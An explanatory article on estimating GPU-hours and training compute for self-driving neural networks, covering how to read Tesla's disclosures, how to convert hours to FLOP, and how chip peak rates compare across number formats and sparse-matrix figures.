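# Estimating the GPU-Hours Needed to Train Driving Neural Networks, and Comparing Compute Across Hardware

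## What a GPU-hour counts

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, or GPU, occupied for one hour. GPUs are chips that do many small calculations at the same time. Their makers designed them to draw images on screens, but neural networks need much the same arithmetic, and most developers of self-driving software now train their networks on GPUs or similar chips. Training occupies many chips for a long time, so developers often state the effort in GPU-hours. Tesla, for example, gives a figure of 70,000 GPU-hours for its 48 driving networks. The unit is easy to add up but also easy to misread, because it measures how long the chips were occupied, and the amount of calculation done in that time depends on things the figure leaves out.

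A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so eight GPUs running for ten hours use 80 GPU-hours, as do 80 GPUs running for one hour. Some papers count in GPU-days instead. In *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, four GPUs running for five days come to 20 GPU-days, which is 480 GPU-hours. When the count includes other kinds of chips, such as Google's TPUs, the correct term is chip-hour or accelerator-hour.

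### Elapsed time and cost

Elapsed time (also "wall-clock time") is the time from the start of a run to its end, and it equals the GPU-hours divided by the number of chips. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports training two designs of driving network on 64 NVIDIA A100 chips. The first stage of training took 4,134 GPU-hours for one design and 2,260 for the other, or roughly 65 and 35 hours of elapsed time. On eight chips, the shorter one would have taken nearly twelve days and the same 2,260 GPU-hours, assuming the chips worked just as efficiently.

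Papers also often report the number of chips but not the hours. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the hardware used for seven driving systems, from eight V100s for a 2022 system to 32 A800s for a 2025 system, but its table has no column for hours. GPU-hours can't be calculated from the number of chips alone, since 32 chips running for a day use 768 GPU-hours and eight chips running for a week use 1,344.

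An occupied GPU counts even when it is idle. IT4Innovations' *Resource Accounting Policy*, the rulebook of a Czech supercomputing centre, counts all the time a user has the machines, whether or not the machines are calculating anything. NCSA's *Job Accounting* has a similar rule for an American machine. If a job asks for one GPU but more memory than comes with it, the rule also counts the GPUs that the extra memory belongs to. A company reporting on its own training may count differently, but an hour a GPU spends waiting for data is normally a full GPU-hour.

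Computing centres also bill in node-hours, where a node is one server with several GPUs. Each node on IT4Innovations' GPU machine has eight GPUs, so using four GPUs for one hour counts as half a node-hour. Reading node-hours as GPU-hours there underestimates the GPU-hours by a factor of eight.

The GPU-hours a computing centre charges for can also differ from the hours its chips run. NERSC, a computing centre for American scientists, multiplies a job's hours by its number of nodes, then by one factor for the job's priority and another for the type of machine. During a sale in September 2023, a three-hour job on seven nodes used the chips for as long as before, but the centre told users it would charge 10.5 GPU node-hours instead of the usual 21 (Hartman-Baker, 2023).

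### Operations and speed

The natural unit for measuring the calculation itself is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Modern chips do this in a single step, but chip makers count it as two FLOP, as does Epoch AI. Some software tools count it as one, which may explain why two estimates of the same training run differ by exactly a factor of two. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a network.

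FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures a chip's speed. FLOP measures the total number of operations in a finished training run. Epoch AI compares GPU-days to "travel-days", because the distance covered in ten days depends on whether one travels on foot, on horseback or by car.

People often confuse amounts of computation with speeds, partly because of the abbreviations. "FLOPs" with a small s is usually an amount and "FLOPS" with a capital S is usually a speed, but the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) notes that the literature uses them almost interchangeably. In *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, a forum discussion, one participant cites a message that used "flops" for both sides of a comparison between the language model GPT-3 and the human brain. The GPT-3 figure was a total, on the order of 10^23 operations, while the brain figure was a speed, which typical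 estimates put near 10^15 operations per second. Reading the GPT-3 figure as a speed would imply a computer a hundred thousand times faster than the fastest supercomputer of the day. A researcher who publishes training-compute totals replied that readers often mistook his totals for speeds. He suspected that the abbreviation was only partly to blame, and that many readers were unclear about what he was measuring.

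Some older papers measure compute in petaflop/s-days. Despite the "per second" in its name, a petaflop/s-day is an amount of compute. It equals the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 operations per second completes in a day, which is a little under 10^20 FLOP.

### From hours to work

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, called parameters. In the forward pass, the computer runs an example, such as a camera image, through the network and gets an output, such as the positions of the cars in the image. It then compares that output with the right answer. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers in reverse and works out which way a small change to each parameter would shrink the error. It makes those changes and moves on to more examples. Epoch AI estimates that the backward pass takes about twice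 as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

This goes on for a very long time. One Waymo training dataset, described later, holds 541 million examples. The amount of arithmetic a training run needs depends on the network and the number of examples it processes. That amount is the same on any chip, but the time it takes depends on the chip.

Everything else here depends on the fact that the work done equals the time multiplied by the chip's speed and by the share of that speed the run used. With several identical chips, the time is the total GPU-hours, converted to seconds if the speed is in FLOP/s. The speed is the peak rate on the manufacturer's data sheet for the number format in use. The share is the utilisation, which Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts between 20% and 70% in machine-learning training.

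Two training runs can both be correctly reported as 80 GPU-hours, or 288,000 seconds of chip time, even though one does twenty times as much computation as the other. Suppose one developer uses old chips with a peak of 100 trillion FLOP/s and averages a quarter of that peak, so the run performs 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP. A second developer uses chips that are ten times as fast and averages half their peak, so the run performs 1.44 × 10^20 FLOP.

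These numbers are invented, but the spread is realistic. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling*, an A100 does about 30 times as many 16-bit calculations in an hour as a P100, an older NVIDIA chip. The Alliance counts an A100 as only four P100s, so its accounting units aren't proportional to the computation done either, at least for the 16-bit arithmetic typical of AI.

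### The kinds of driving network

For most of the field's history, engineers split driving software into stages that found the objects around the car, predicted where they would go, chose a path and steered. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that each stage has a clear job and you can see which one failed, but that a stage can improve at its own job without the car driving any better. A stage could contain many small networks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and telling when a light turns green, and says that fewer, larger models work better. The number of networks a GPU-hour figure covers is therefore a poor guide to how large the figure is.

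Camera perception networks take in images and output a description of the vehicles, lanes, signs and free space in the scene. Their inputs contain a lot of data, and most of what follows about cameras applies to these networks.

Motion forecasting and planning networks take the output of perception as their input. Forecasting predicts how other road users will move, and planning picks a path for the car itself. In the Waymo study by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, the network receives the position, heading, velocity and size of each nearby road user over the past five seconds, the road as a set of line segments, and the state of the traffic lights, but no images. From this it predicts the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. This input is compact, and the networks are small. For a given amount of training compute, the best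 size of language model is about 50 times the best size of motion model. The Waymo team guesses that a driving network needs more examples to learn the less common kinds of driving, so more of the compute should go into data and less into parameters.

End-to-end networks turn sensor data into a driving action or a planned path, and all their parts are trained together. Use of the term varies. Early versions produced a steering angle from a camera image. Guan and colleagues also count systems that detect objects and draw maps as intermediate steps, as long as those steps are trained to serve the final plan. Waymo trains its main model end to end but keeps the intermediate descriptions and adds a separate checking system after the model.

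World models generate driving scenes, and some developers use them as simulators. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes others who use the model's internal representation of the scene for planning, or who train a driving network to predict future images as an additional task. Waymo (2026) built its world model by adapting Genie 3, a general video-world generator from Google DeepMind, to produce matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light). Google DeepMind had already trained Genie 3 on an enormous collection of videos, and a GPU-hour figure for Waymo's adaptation alone would leave out that pre-training. Epoch AI recommends counting such pre-training.

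### Cameras, video and the computer in the car

Camera-based networks take in much more data per example than the other networks do. The test cars of Yang and colleagues carry seven cameras, but the team mostly used two to save computing. With images from nine moments, each example contained 18 images, or almost nine million numbers even after each image was shrunk to 320 by 512 pixels. The older of their two designs turned each image into 160 tokens (packets of numbers that the network handles as single items), which made 2,880 tokens per example. All seven cameras would have produced 10,080. The newer design compressed the 18 images into 900 tokens before they reached the part of the network that needs the most computing. It took 2,260 GPU-hours, compared with 4,134 for the older design, and predicted the car's path slightly better. Both designs used the same type of chip and the same data,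 so their GPU-hours can be compared fairly, though neither figure includes training the small language model from which both started.

Raw video makes the input far larger. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of notes on an October 2025 talk by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, describes seven cameras that each record 36 five-megapixel frames a second, with 30 seconds of history. Cut into patches of five by five pixels, that video makes about 1.5 billion patches. With maps, audio and motion data, the notes put the input at 2 billion tokens, from which the network must produce two tokens, one for the next steering command and one for the next acceleration. The 2 billion figure is unsuitable for estimating training compute as it stands, because it describes the input before any compression.

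The computer in the car also has to run the finished network many times a second on limited power. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model that writes out its reasoning, came in sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and took 99 milliseconds to respond in road tests. Waymo's EMMA is an end-to-end model built on Google's Gemini. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes EMMA's developers on the "challenges for real-world deployment", including the large amount of computation it needs. Much of the work on tokens also addresses the limits of in-car hardware. In *Efficient Multi-Camera Tokenization with Triplanes for End-to-End Driving*, Ivanovic, Saltori and colleagues (2025) devised tokens whose number doesn't grow with the number of cameras or their resolution, so that large models can run fast enough in a vehicle.

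A car's computer limits the size of the network it can run, but not how long developers can train that network. They can also train much larger networks that never leave the data centre. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes "teacher" models too big to run on vehicles, whose skills the company passes on to smaller "students" that do. An estimate based on the student's size could miss most of the training.

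### Who needs the estimate

Engineers first need an estimate of GPU-hours when they ask for chips and money. NLR, an American national laboratory, has its users multiply the hours per job by the number of nodes, a charge factor, and the number of runs they expect. The number of runs is easy to forget, and development involves many that fail or only test an idea. Epoch AI advises leaving those runs out when comparing finished models. A network's compute budget and its published training compute can therefore differ widely even when both are correct.

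Forecasters compare training runs from different years, and so on different chips, which makes GPU-hours of little use to them until they convert the hours to FLOP. Regulators need the same conversion because some laws impose duties once a model's training compute passes a set number of FLOP. A developer that records only GPU-hours has to convert them to know whether its model has passed that threshold.

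## What developers of driving networks have reported

Tesla states on its recruiting page, *AI & Robotics*, that a full build of its self-driving software involves 48 networks, which take 70,000 GPU-hours to train and together output 1,000 predictions at each moment of driving. It does not say which chip the GPU-hours refer to. Some of the networks analyse images from a single camera, while others combine video from all the cameras into a view of the road from above.

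The 70,000 GPU-hours cover all 48 networks, an average of about 1,460 GPU-hours per network, or two months on a single GPU. The full build would take about eight years on one GPU, about a year on a server with eight GPUs, and about twelve hours on 5,760 GPUs of the same kind, if the work divided perfectly among them.

Even the average of 1,460 isn't much use, because a network that handles video from every camera probably needs far more training than one that handles single images. The number of networks also depends partly on how Tesla chose to divide the work. Morris, in *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Discusses Autopilot, Full Self-Driving, PyTorch*, describes networks that Tesla called "hydranets". Each has a shared trunk, which processes the input once, and many "heads" that use the result for different tasks. The 48 networks make 1,000 predictions, an average of about 21 each. Tesla could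 have split the same tasks among more or fewer networks, which would also have changed the total training time.

### A figure from 2019

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, gave the same three numbers (48 networks, 70,000 GPU-hours and 1,000 predictions) in the late 2019 talk that Morris was writing about. Tesla also published them on its website. InsideEVs' *What's Behind Tesla's Neural Network For Autopilot And Self-Driving?* quotes an early version of the page, which refers to "Autopilot" networks and a fleet of nearly one million vehicles. By mid-2026 Tesla had changed "Autopilot" to "Self-Driving" and the fleet to "millions of vehicles", but the three numbers were the same.

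Someone probably updated the text around the three numbers and left the numbers alone, because the real figures are very unlikely to have all stayed the same for more than six years while Tesla replaced both its chips and its software. So the hours almost certainly describe the 2019 software, and they can't originally have been hours on NVIDIA's A100, which came out in 2020.

The networks have also changed. In the October 2025 talk mentioned earlier, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy described one large network that takes in camera video and produces steering and acceleration commands. An estimate of 70,000 GPU-hours for training Tesla's current system is probably based on an old measurement of a different kind of network.

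### From GPU-hours to megawatts

Tesla's later disclosures are mostly about how much hardware it owns. In 2021 Karpathy presented a new training cluster, a group of connected servers that can work on the same job. Shapiro reports in *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*, on NVIDIA's blog, that the cluster had 720 servers with eight A100s each, or 5,760 GPUs, and a claimed speed of 1.8 exaflops (1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s).

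The article also describes a training dataset of about one million ten-second clips, recorded at 36 frames a second and taking up 1.5 petabytes. The clips total roughly 2,800 hours of driving. This dataset is not a reliable check on the 70,000 GPU-hours, because that figure became public two years before the cluster and the clips did. Shapiro also says the network goes through the clips "over and over" but doesn't give the number of passes, which affects the amount of calculation.

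By 2025 Tesla was measuring its computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which express a mixture of chips as the number of NVIDIA H100s with the same peak rate. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with its third-quarter results, put its Cortex cluster in Texas at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster needn't contain 81,000 chips, since a chip faster than the H100 counts as more than one. The figure also depends on the number format used to compare peak rates, which Tesla didn't specify.

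Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists more than 100,000 H100-equivalents for Cortex 1 and more than 130,000 for a second cluster, Cortex 2. Together that is more than 230,000, but Tesla may have had far fewer running. Cortex 2 was still in "early ramp", and according to a note below the list, capacity at this stage includes expected capacity.

One quarter later, Tesla switched to reporting its computing capacity in megawatts of electrical power. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists more than 90 megawatts for Cortex 1 and more than 115 for Cortex 2. Tesla said it had more than doubled its computing in Texas in the first half of the year, "in terms of MW of compute". Because newer chips usually do more calculation per watt, calculating capacity may have grown faster than power. A power figure can also include or leave out cooling and other equipment, and converting megawatts to a number of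 chips requires further assumptions.

The clusters had grown again by October. In *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Chinese report on Tesla's third-quarter results, 苏 (2026) gives more than 105 megawatts for Cortex 1, more than 120 for Cortex 2, and a plan to reach 400 megawatts of training capacity by the end of 2026. A chart of planned capacity in Tesla's second-quarter update already had a scale running up to 400 megawatts. The two clusters' stated minimums add up to 225 megawatts, so as much as 175 may have been left to install in about ten weeks. Because the 400 megawatts is a target, entering it in a dataset as existing hardware would be a mistake.

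These figures can't be combined into one growth trend from 2019 to 2026, because the first measures the chip time Tesla used to train a set of networks and all the later ones measure amounts of hardware.

### Capacity and use

A cluster's size limits how many GPU-hours a training run can use there in a given period. The 5,760 A100s could supply at most 138,240 GPU-hours a day, so a 90-day run on this cluster alone could have used at most about 12.4 million. The actual figure could be much lower. If Tesla had given one network a tenth of the cluster for 30 days, that run would have used about 415,000 GPU-hours, a thirtieth of the 90-day limit.

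Tesla's figures for its clusters don't show how many of the chips a particular run used, or for how long.

Probably no single network gets the whole cluster. Karpathy said in 2021 that Tesla needed to "train a massive neural network and experiment a lot", and Shapiro reports that 20 engineers could work on different parts of one network at the same time. Each of them would want to test changes. By 2026 the driving software also shared hardware with software for humanoid robots. Tesla describes Cortex 2 as supporting the development of both, so the cluster's total compute would overstate even the compute spent on all driving work.

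Tesla's lists of capacity cover car factories and battery plants as well as computing clusters, and Tesla notes that installed capacity isn't the same as the current rate of production. A factory that can build 375,000 cars a year may build fewer, and a training cluster may similarly be partly idle.

Cluster size still gives some information about a company's plans and the largest run it could attempt. A developer with 64 GPUs would need almost 18 years to finish a ten-million-GPU-hour run. But a company that doubles its cluster may train one network for longer, run twice as many experiments or start work on robots, and the hardware figure is the same in each case.

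### Disclosures side by side

The table lists Tesla's figures alongside those for some of the research systems from the previous section. Where a source describes only a cluster, the GPU-hours figure is the most the cluster could supply in a day.

| Disclosure | Hardware | Duration | GPU-hours | Needed to interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, full build of 48 networks | Unnamed GPUs | Not given | 70,000 | Chip, number format, utilisation |
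| Shapiro, Tesla's 2021 cluster | 5,760 A100s | None, as this is capacity | At most 138,240 a day | Share and duration of each run |
| Tesla, Cortex in 2025 | 81,000 H100-equivalents | None, as this is capacity | At most 1.9 million H100-equivalent hours a day | Number format, share and duration of each run |
| Yang and colleagues, older design | 64 A100s | About 65 hours | 4,134 | Later training stages, pre-training of the language model |
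| Yang and colleagues, newer design | 64 A100s | About 35 hours | 2,260 | Later training stages, pre-training of the language model |
| Xu and colleagues, a 2022 system | 8 V100s | Not listed | Unknown | Hours |
| Xu and colleagues, a 2025 system | 32 A800s | Not listed | Unknown | Hours |

The papers by Yang and colleagues describe much smaller efforts than Tesla's, but their figures are easier to use. They report the chip, the number of chips and the GPU-hours for a stated stage of training, so a reader can estimate the number of operations by assuming little more than the number format and the utilisation.

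Comparing the rows directly is risky. Tesla's full build took about 17 times as many GPU-hours as the first stage of Yang's older design, but Tesla's figure covers a whole set of networks, while Yang's covers part of the training of one. The difference in operations is probably smaller, because Tesla's chips were older than the A100 and likely did less work per hour. Waymo's study of motion forecasting reports its training in operations, which removes the problem of different chips but not of scope.

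### A checklist for scope

Two developers can use the same chips equally well and still publish GPU-hour figures that differ tenfold if one counts only the last training run and the other counts a year of work. These questions help establish what a figure covers.

1. Does it cover one network or many? Tesla's 70,000 GPU-hours cover 48. If a developer later merges its networks into one, compare the new figure with the old total and not with the old average.

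2. Does it cover the final run or all the experiments? Tesla's phrase "a full build" suggests a finished set of networks, without the failed attempts and tests that came before. The total for a research team could be many times larger.

3. Which stages of training does it include? Yang and colleagues' figures are for the first stage. Tesla reported in 2026 that it had improved the reinforcement learning stage of its training, in which a network tries out actions and gets a score for the results. A figure for the earlier stages alone would miss that work.

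4. Did the developer start from a network that someone had already trained, as Waymo did with Genie 3? The developer's own GPU-hours can then be a small part of the compute that went into the finished network.

5. Who or what labelled the data? On its recruiting page Tesla describes using algorithms to produce the right answers for training, by combining a vehicle's sensor data across space and time. This takes computing too, especially if large networks do the labelling. The 70,000 GPU-hours are for training the networks, so they probably exclude it.

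6. Does the figure include simulation? Tesla also describes realistic simulated scenes for testing its software. Testing normally falls outside a training figure. When a network learns by driving in a simulator, however, the simulation is part of the training, and the chips that generate the scenes may be different from the chips that update the network.

7. How often does the developer repeat the training? Morris notes that Tesla must frequently rebuild and update its software. Twelve full builds a year at 70,000 GPU-hours each would come to 840,000, though a developer can save much of that by continuing from the previous version's parameters.

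8. Are there other versions for other cars? In 2026 Tesla began delivering a "lite" version of its software for cars with an older computer, which it made by transferring the driving behaviour of the main version. The training for such a version may appear in the main figure, in a separate one or nowhere.

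## What one chip can do in an hour

A chip's peak rate is the speed it would reach if all its arithmetic units did useful work on every tick of its clock. Training runs fall well short of that, often because the units are waiting for data. But the peak is an upper limit and it is on the maker's data sheet, so Epoch AI uses it as the standard basis for comparing chips. It follows from the chip's design:

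peak rate = number of cores × clock speed × operations per core per cycle

A core is a unit that does arithmetic, and a cycle is one tick of the chip's clock. NVIDIA's chips have thousands of general-purpose cores, which the company calls CUDA cores. Each can do one multiply-add on 32-bit numbers per cycle, which counts as two operations.

The V100, NVIDIA's main training chip before the A100, has 5,120 CUDA cores and a top clock speed of 1.53 gigahertz, or 1.53 billion cycles a second. Multiplying 5,120 by 1.53 billion and then by two gives 15.7 trillion FLOP/s, or 15.7 teraFLOP/s. The A100 has 6,912 CUDA cores at 1.41 gigahertz, so the same calculation gives 19.5 teraFLOP/s. The core counts and clock speeds are from NVIDIA (2020), which describes the A100's design. Both results match the chips' data sheets, NVIDIA (2019) for the V100 and NVIDIA (2021) for the A100.

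The A100 has 35% more CUDA cores than the V100 but is only 24% faster when using them, because its clock is slower. The three versions of the V100 all have 5,120 CUDA cores, but their peak rates are 14, 15.7 and 16.4 teraFLOP/s.

### Tensor cores

CUDA cores do only a small part of the arithmetic in most modern training. Most training time goes to multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, and NVIDIA's training chips have had separate tensor cores for this since the V100. A V100 tensor core multiplies small matrices of 16-bit numbers and does 64 multiply-adds per cycle, while a CUDA core does one.

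The V100 has 640 tensor cores that each do 128 operations per cycle, so the formula gives a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s. The A100 has only 432 tensor cores and a slower clock, but each core does 256 multiply-adds, or 512 operations, per cycle. Its peak is therefore 312 teraFLOP/s, two and a half times the V100's.

The formula works for both chips. Comparing chips by core count alone is unreliable, because the operations per core per cycle can quadruple from one design to the next, and few people who quote a core count also quote that figure.

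The same thing happens between chips of similar age. The RTX 4090 is a gaming graphics card that can also train networks, while the H100 is a data-centre chip that costs many times as much. The RTX 4090 figures below come from *RTX 4090*, a page by the GPU rental company Vast.ai, and the H100's core counts come from NVIDIA (2022).

| | RTX 4090 | H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores | 16,384 | 16,896 |
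| Tensor cores | 512 | 528 |
| 32-bit rate on the CUDA cores | 82.6 teraFLOP/s | 67 teraFLOP/s |
| 16-bit rate on the tensor cores | 165 teraFLOP/s | 990 teraFLOP/s |

The RTX 4090 has 97% as many CUDA cores and tensor cores as the H100. Its CUDA cores give it a higher total rate than the H100's because they run at 2.52 gigahertz. Its tensor cores reach only a sixth of the H100's rate because each does 64 multiply-adds per cycle, the same as the V100's, compared with 512 for the H100's.

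The RTX 4090 has a second 16-bit tensor rate, 330 teraFLOP/s, which applies when the chip also keeps its running totals in 16 bits. Training normally keeps them in 32 bits, because a 16-bit total loses small contributions once it has grown large, so estimates should use 165 teraFLOP/s. The V100 and A100 run at the same speed either way.

NVIDIA lists rates but no clock speed on its H100 product page. Those rates correspond to clocks of about 1.98 gigahertz for the CUDA cores and 1.83 for the tensor cores, so NVIDIA probably assumed two different clocks. Applying the faster clock to the tensor cores would give a peak 8% too high. A published rate is therefore safer than a calculated one, unless it is preliminary. In 2022, NVIDIA initially announced H100 rates of 60 teraFLOP/s for the CUDA cores and 1,000 for the tensor cores, but the product page now lists 67 and the equivalent of 990.

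### What counts as a core

An A100's CUDA core does about 2.8 billion operations a second. Google also calls parts of its TPUs "cores", but each is a much larger block containing several big matrix-multiplying units. The TPU v4 has two of these cores and a 16-bit peak of 275 trillion operations a second, or roughly 137 trillion per core.

Tesla's Dojo D1, a training chip presented in 2021, has 354 cores, each a small but complete processor with its own memory. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* gives the D1's speed as 362 teraFLOP/s, or about a trillion operations a second per core. One TPU v4 core does as much as about 135 D1 cores or nearly 49,000 of the A100's CUDA cores, although the CUDA figure is for 32-bit numbers. The D1 has 177 times as many cores as the TPU v4, but its peak speed is only about a third higher.

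The word "core" also causes mistakes in formulas for training compute. Some writers multiply the training time by the "number of cores", the peak rate and the utilisation. Data sheets give the peak rate of a whole chip, so "cores" here has to mean chips. Entering 6,912 for a single A100, which has that many cores, would make the answer 6,912 times too high, an error large enough that most people would probably notice it. The mistake is easier to miss with TPUs, because researchers often do count TPU cores, and 512 TPU v4 cores are 256 chips, so the answer would be only twice too high.

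### Number formats

A chip has a different peak rate for each number format. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent. More exponent bits allow larger and smaller values, and more digit bits allow finer distinctions between values.

An FP64 number has 64 bits and is precise to about 16 decimal digits. Physicists and weather forecasters often need that much precision, but neural networks don't. The A100 reaches 9.7 teraFLOP/s in FP64 on its general-purpose units and 19.5 on its tensor cores.

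FP32 uses 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the digits, which gives about seven decimal digits of precision. It was still the default for AI training in 2020, according to NVIDIA, and it ran on the CUDA cores.

TF32 lets FP32 programs use the A100's tensor cores. The numbers stay in memory as FP32, but the tensor core uses only 10 of the 23 mantissa bits when it multiplies, then produces an FP32 result. This raises the A100's peak eightfold, from 19.5 to 156 teraFLOP/s. NVIDIA designed TF32 to work without any change to the user's program, so when a paper reports training "in FP32" on A100s, either peak could apply.

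Of its 16 bits, FP16 uses 5 for the exponent and 10 for the digits, while BF16 uses 8 and 7, so BF16 covers the same range as FP32 at much lower precision. The wider range helps in training because corrections to parameters can be so small that FP16 rounds them to zero. The A100's tensor cores run both formats at 312 teraFLOP/s. The V100's tensor cores handle FP16 but not BF16.

NVIDIA added FP8 with the H100, in two layouts: one with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, for values that need more precision, and one with 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits, for values that need more range. The H100 runs FP8 arithmetic at twice its 16-bit rate. However, NVIDIA's software for FP8 training switches between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic layer by layer, so a run its developer describes as FP8 may do some of its work at the 16-bit rate.

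FP4 has only 16 possible bit patterns, so NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, gives each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor. The H100 doesn't support FP4 arithmetic in hardware, but the Blackwell chips that followed it do.

Epoch AI found that among chips with dedicated support for the shorter formats, TF32 was on average about 5 times as fast as FP32 on the same chip, and 16-bit tensor arithmetic was about 8 times as fast. On the H100, TF32 was 7 times as fast as FP32 and 16-bit was 15 times as fast. Shorter numbers take up less space on the chip and in memory, but Epoch AI attributes part of the gain to new matrix instructions and to designers optimising the H100 for these formats.

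An operation counts as one FLOP in every number format, so training the same network on the same examples takes about the same number of FLOP in FP8 as in FP32, though the training time differs.

### Doubled figures for sparse matrices

Since the A100, NVIDIA has also published rates for sparse matrices, in which many of the entries are zero. If at most two values in every group of four are non-zero, the A100 can store just those values and their positions, and skip the multiplications by zero. This halves the multiplications, but NVIDIA counts the skipped ones too, so the published 16-bit rate rises from 312 to 624 teraFLOP/s.

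Ordinary training doesn't benefit from sparsity. In NVIDIA's recipe, developers train the network with full (dense) matrices, then remove half the parameters and train the rest a little longer. The speed-up comes mainly when the finished network runs. In 2020, NVIDIA described faster training with sparse matrices as an active research area. An estimate of training compute should therefore use the dense rate unless the developer reports otherwise.

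The A100 data sheet lists both dense and sparse rates, but the H100 product page lists only sparse rates for the tensor cores, such as 1,979 teraFLOP/s for BF16. According to a footnote on NVIDIA's H100 data sheet, the rates are half as high without sparsity. Comparing the H100's sparse BF16 rate with the A100's dense rate of 312 teraFLOP/s would make the H100 look 6.3 times as fast, when the ratio of their dense rates is 3.2.

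NVIDIA lists throughput for its Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, as totals for a board of eight GPUs, and most of these totals are sparse rates. The B200 board's 36,000 teraFLOP/s in BF16 has to be divided by eight to get the rate per chip and then by two to get the dense rate, which is 2,250 teraFLOP/s. Using the board's figure for a single chip's dense rate would overstate it by a factor of 16. The sparse rate isn't always twice the dense rate, however. In FP4, the B300 is rated at 18,000 teraFLOP/s per chip with sparsity and 13,500 without it.

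Some comparisons between chips also use sparse figures. Shapiro's article on Tesla's cluster repeats NVIDIA's claim that the A100 is up to 20 times as fast as the previous generation. In its 2020 description, NVIDIA gets a 20-fold gain for training by comparing the A100's sparse TF32 rate of 312 teraflops with the V100's FP32 rate of 15.7 teraflops. With dense 16-bit matrices on both chips, the gain is 2.5-fold.

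A similar mismatch may explain the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's estimate, cited earlier, that an A100 does about 30 times as many 16-bit calculations as a P100. NVIDIA lists the P100's 16-bit rate as 21.2 teraFLOP/s, and the A100's dense rate is about 15 times that. Dividing the A100's sparse rate by the same figure gives 29, as does dividing its dense rate by the P100's 32-bit rate.

### Five chips compared

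The table gives the dense peak rate of each chip's server version in teraFLOP/s. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA lists it as available, but still described its specifications as preliminary in the June 2026 data sheet.

| Format | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, general-purpose units | 7.8 | 9.7 | 34 | 37 | 33 |
| FP32, CUDA cores | 15.7 | 19.5 | 67 | 75 | 130 |
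| TF32, tensor cores | None | 156 | 495 | 1,125 | 2,000 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 125 | 312 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| BF16, tensor cores | None | 312 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| FP8, tensor cores | None | None | 1,979 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| FP4, tensor cores | None | None | None | 9,000 | 35,000 |
| FP16 operations in one hour at peak | 4.5 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 8.1 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 |

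In an hour at peak, a chip performs 3,600 times as many operations as it does in a second. In FP16, a Rubin chip can do as much in one hour as a V100 can in 32. A Rubin working in FP4 has more than 2,200 times the peak rate of a V100 working in FP32.

A new chip's speedup depends on the number format. Rubin has 3.9 times the B200's peak rate in FP8 and FP4 but 1.8 times its rate in BF16. NVIDIA's projection that Rubin can train large language models with a quarter as many GPUs relies partly on the FP4 increase. A team that trains its driving network in BF16 would get less than twice the peak speed by switching from the B200 to Rubin.

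Some rates have gone down. The B300 is newer than the B200, but its FP64 rate is 1.25 teraFLOP/s, compared with 37 for the B200 and 7.8 for the V100. Rubin's FP64 rate is back up to 33. NVIDIA also lists 200 for 64-bit matrix multiplication, which Rubin achieves by combining many lower-precision operations on its tensor cores. The 200 counts only the useful 64-bit results, not all the lower-precision operations used to produce them.

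### Tesla's 1.8 exaflops

A quoted speed should include the number format, because a chip's peak speed depends on it. Tesla claimed 1.8 exaflops for its 2021 cluster of 5,760 A100s. This is the chips' combined peak in dense 16-bit arithmetic, since each A100 peaks at 312 teraFLOP/s and 5,760 × 312 teraFLOP/s is 1.797 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The same cluster has a peak of 0.9 exaflops in TF32 and 3.6 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic with sparse matrices. In FP64, its peak is 0.11 exaflops on the tensor cores and half that on the general-purpose units.

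Shapiro also quotes Karpathy's belief that, in terms of flops, the cluster was "roughly the No. 5 supercomputer in the world". The usual ranking, the Top500, is based on a machine's measured speed when solving a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The leader at the time, Japan's Fugaku, had reached 0.44 exaflops. If Tesla's 1.8 exaflops had been measured the same way, its cluster would have ranked first, at about four times the speed of Fugaku.

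Fifth place was still a reasonable guess. NVIDIA's Selene, which held that place with about 0.063 exaflops, also ran on A100s but had fewer of them. Tesla's cluster could have beaten Selene by reaching 57% of its 64-bit tensor-core peak. Shapiro's article doesn't include a measurement of the cluster's 64-bit speed, and Tesla had little reason to make one, since it hardly matters for training neural networks.

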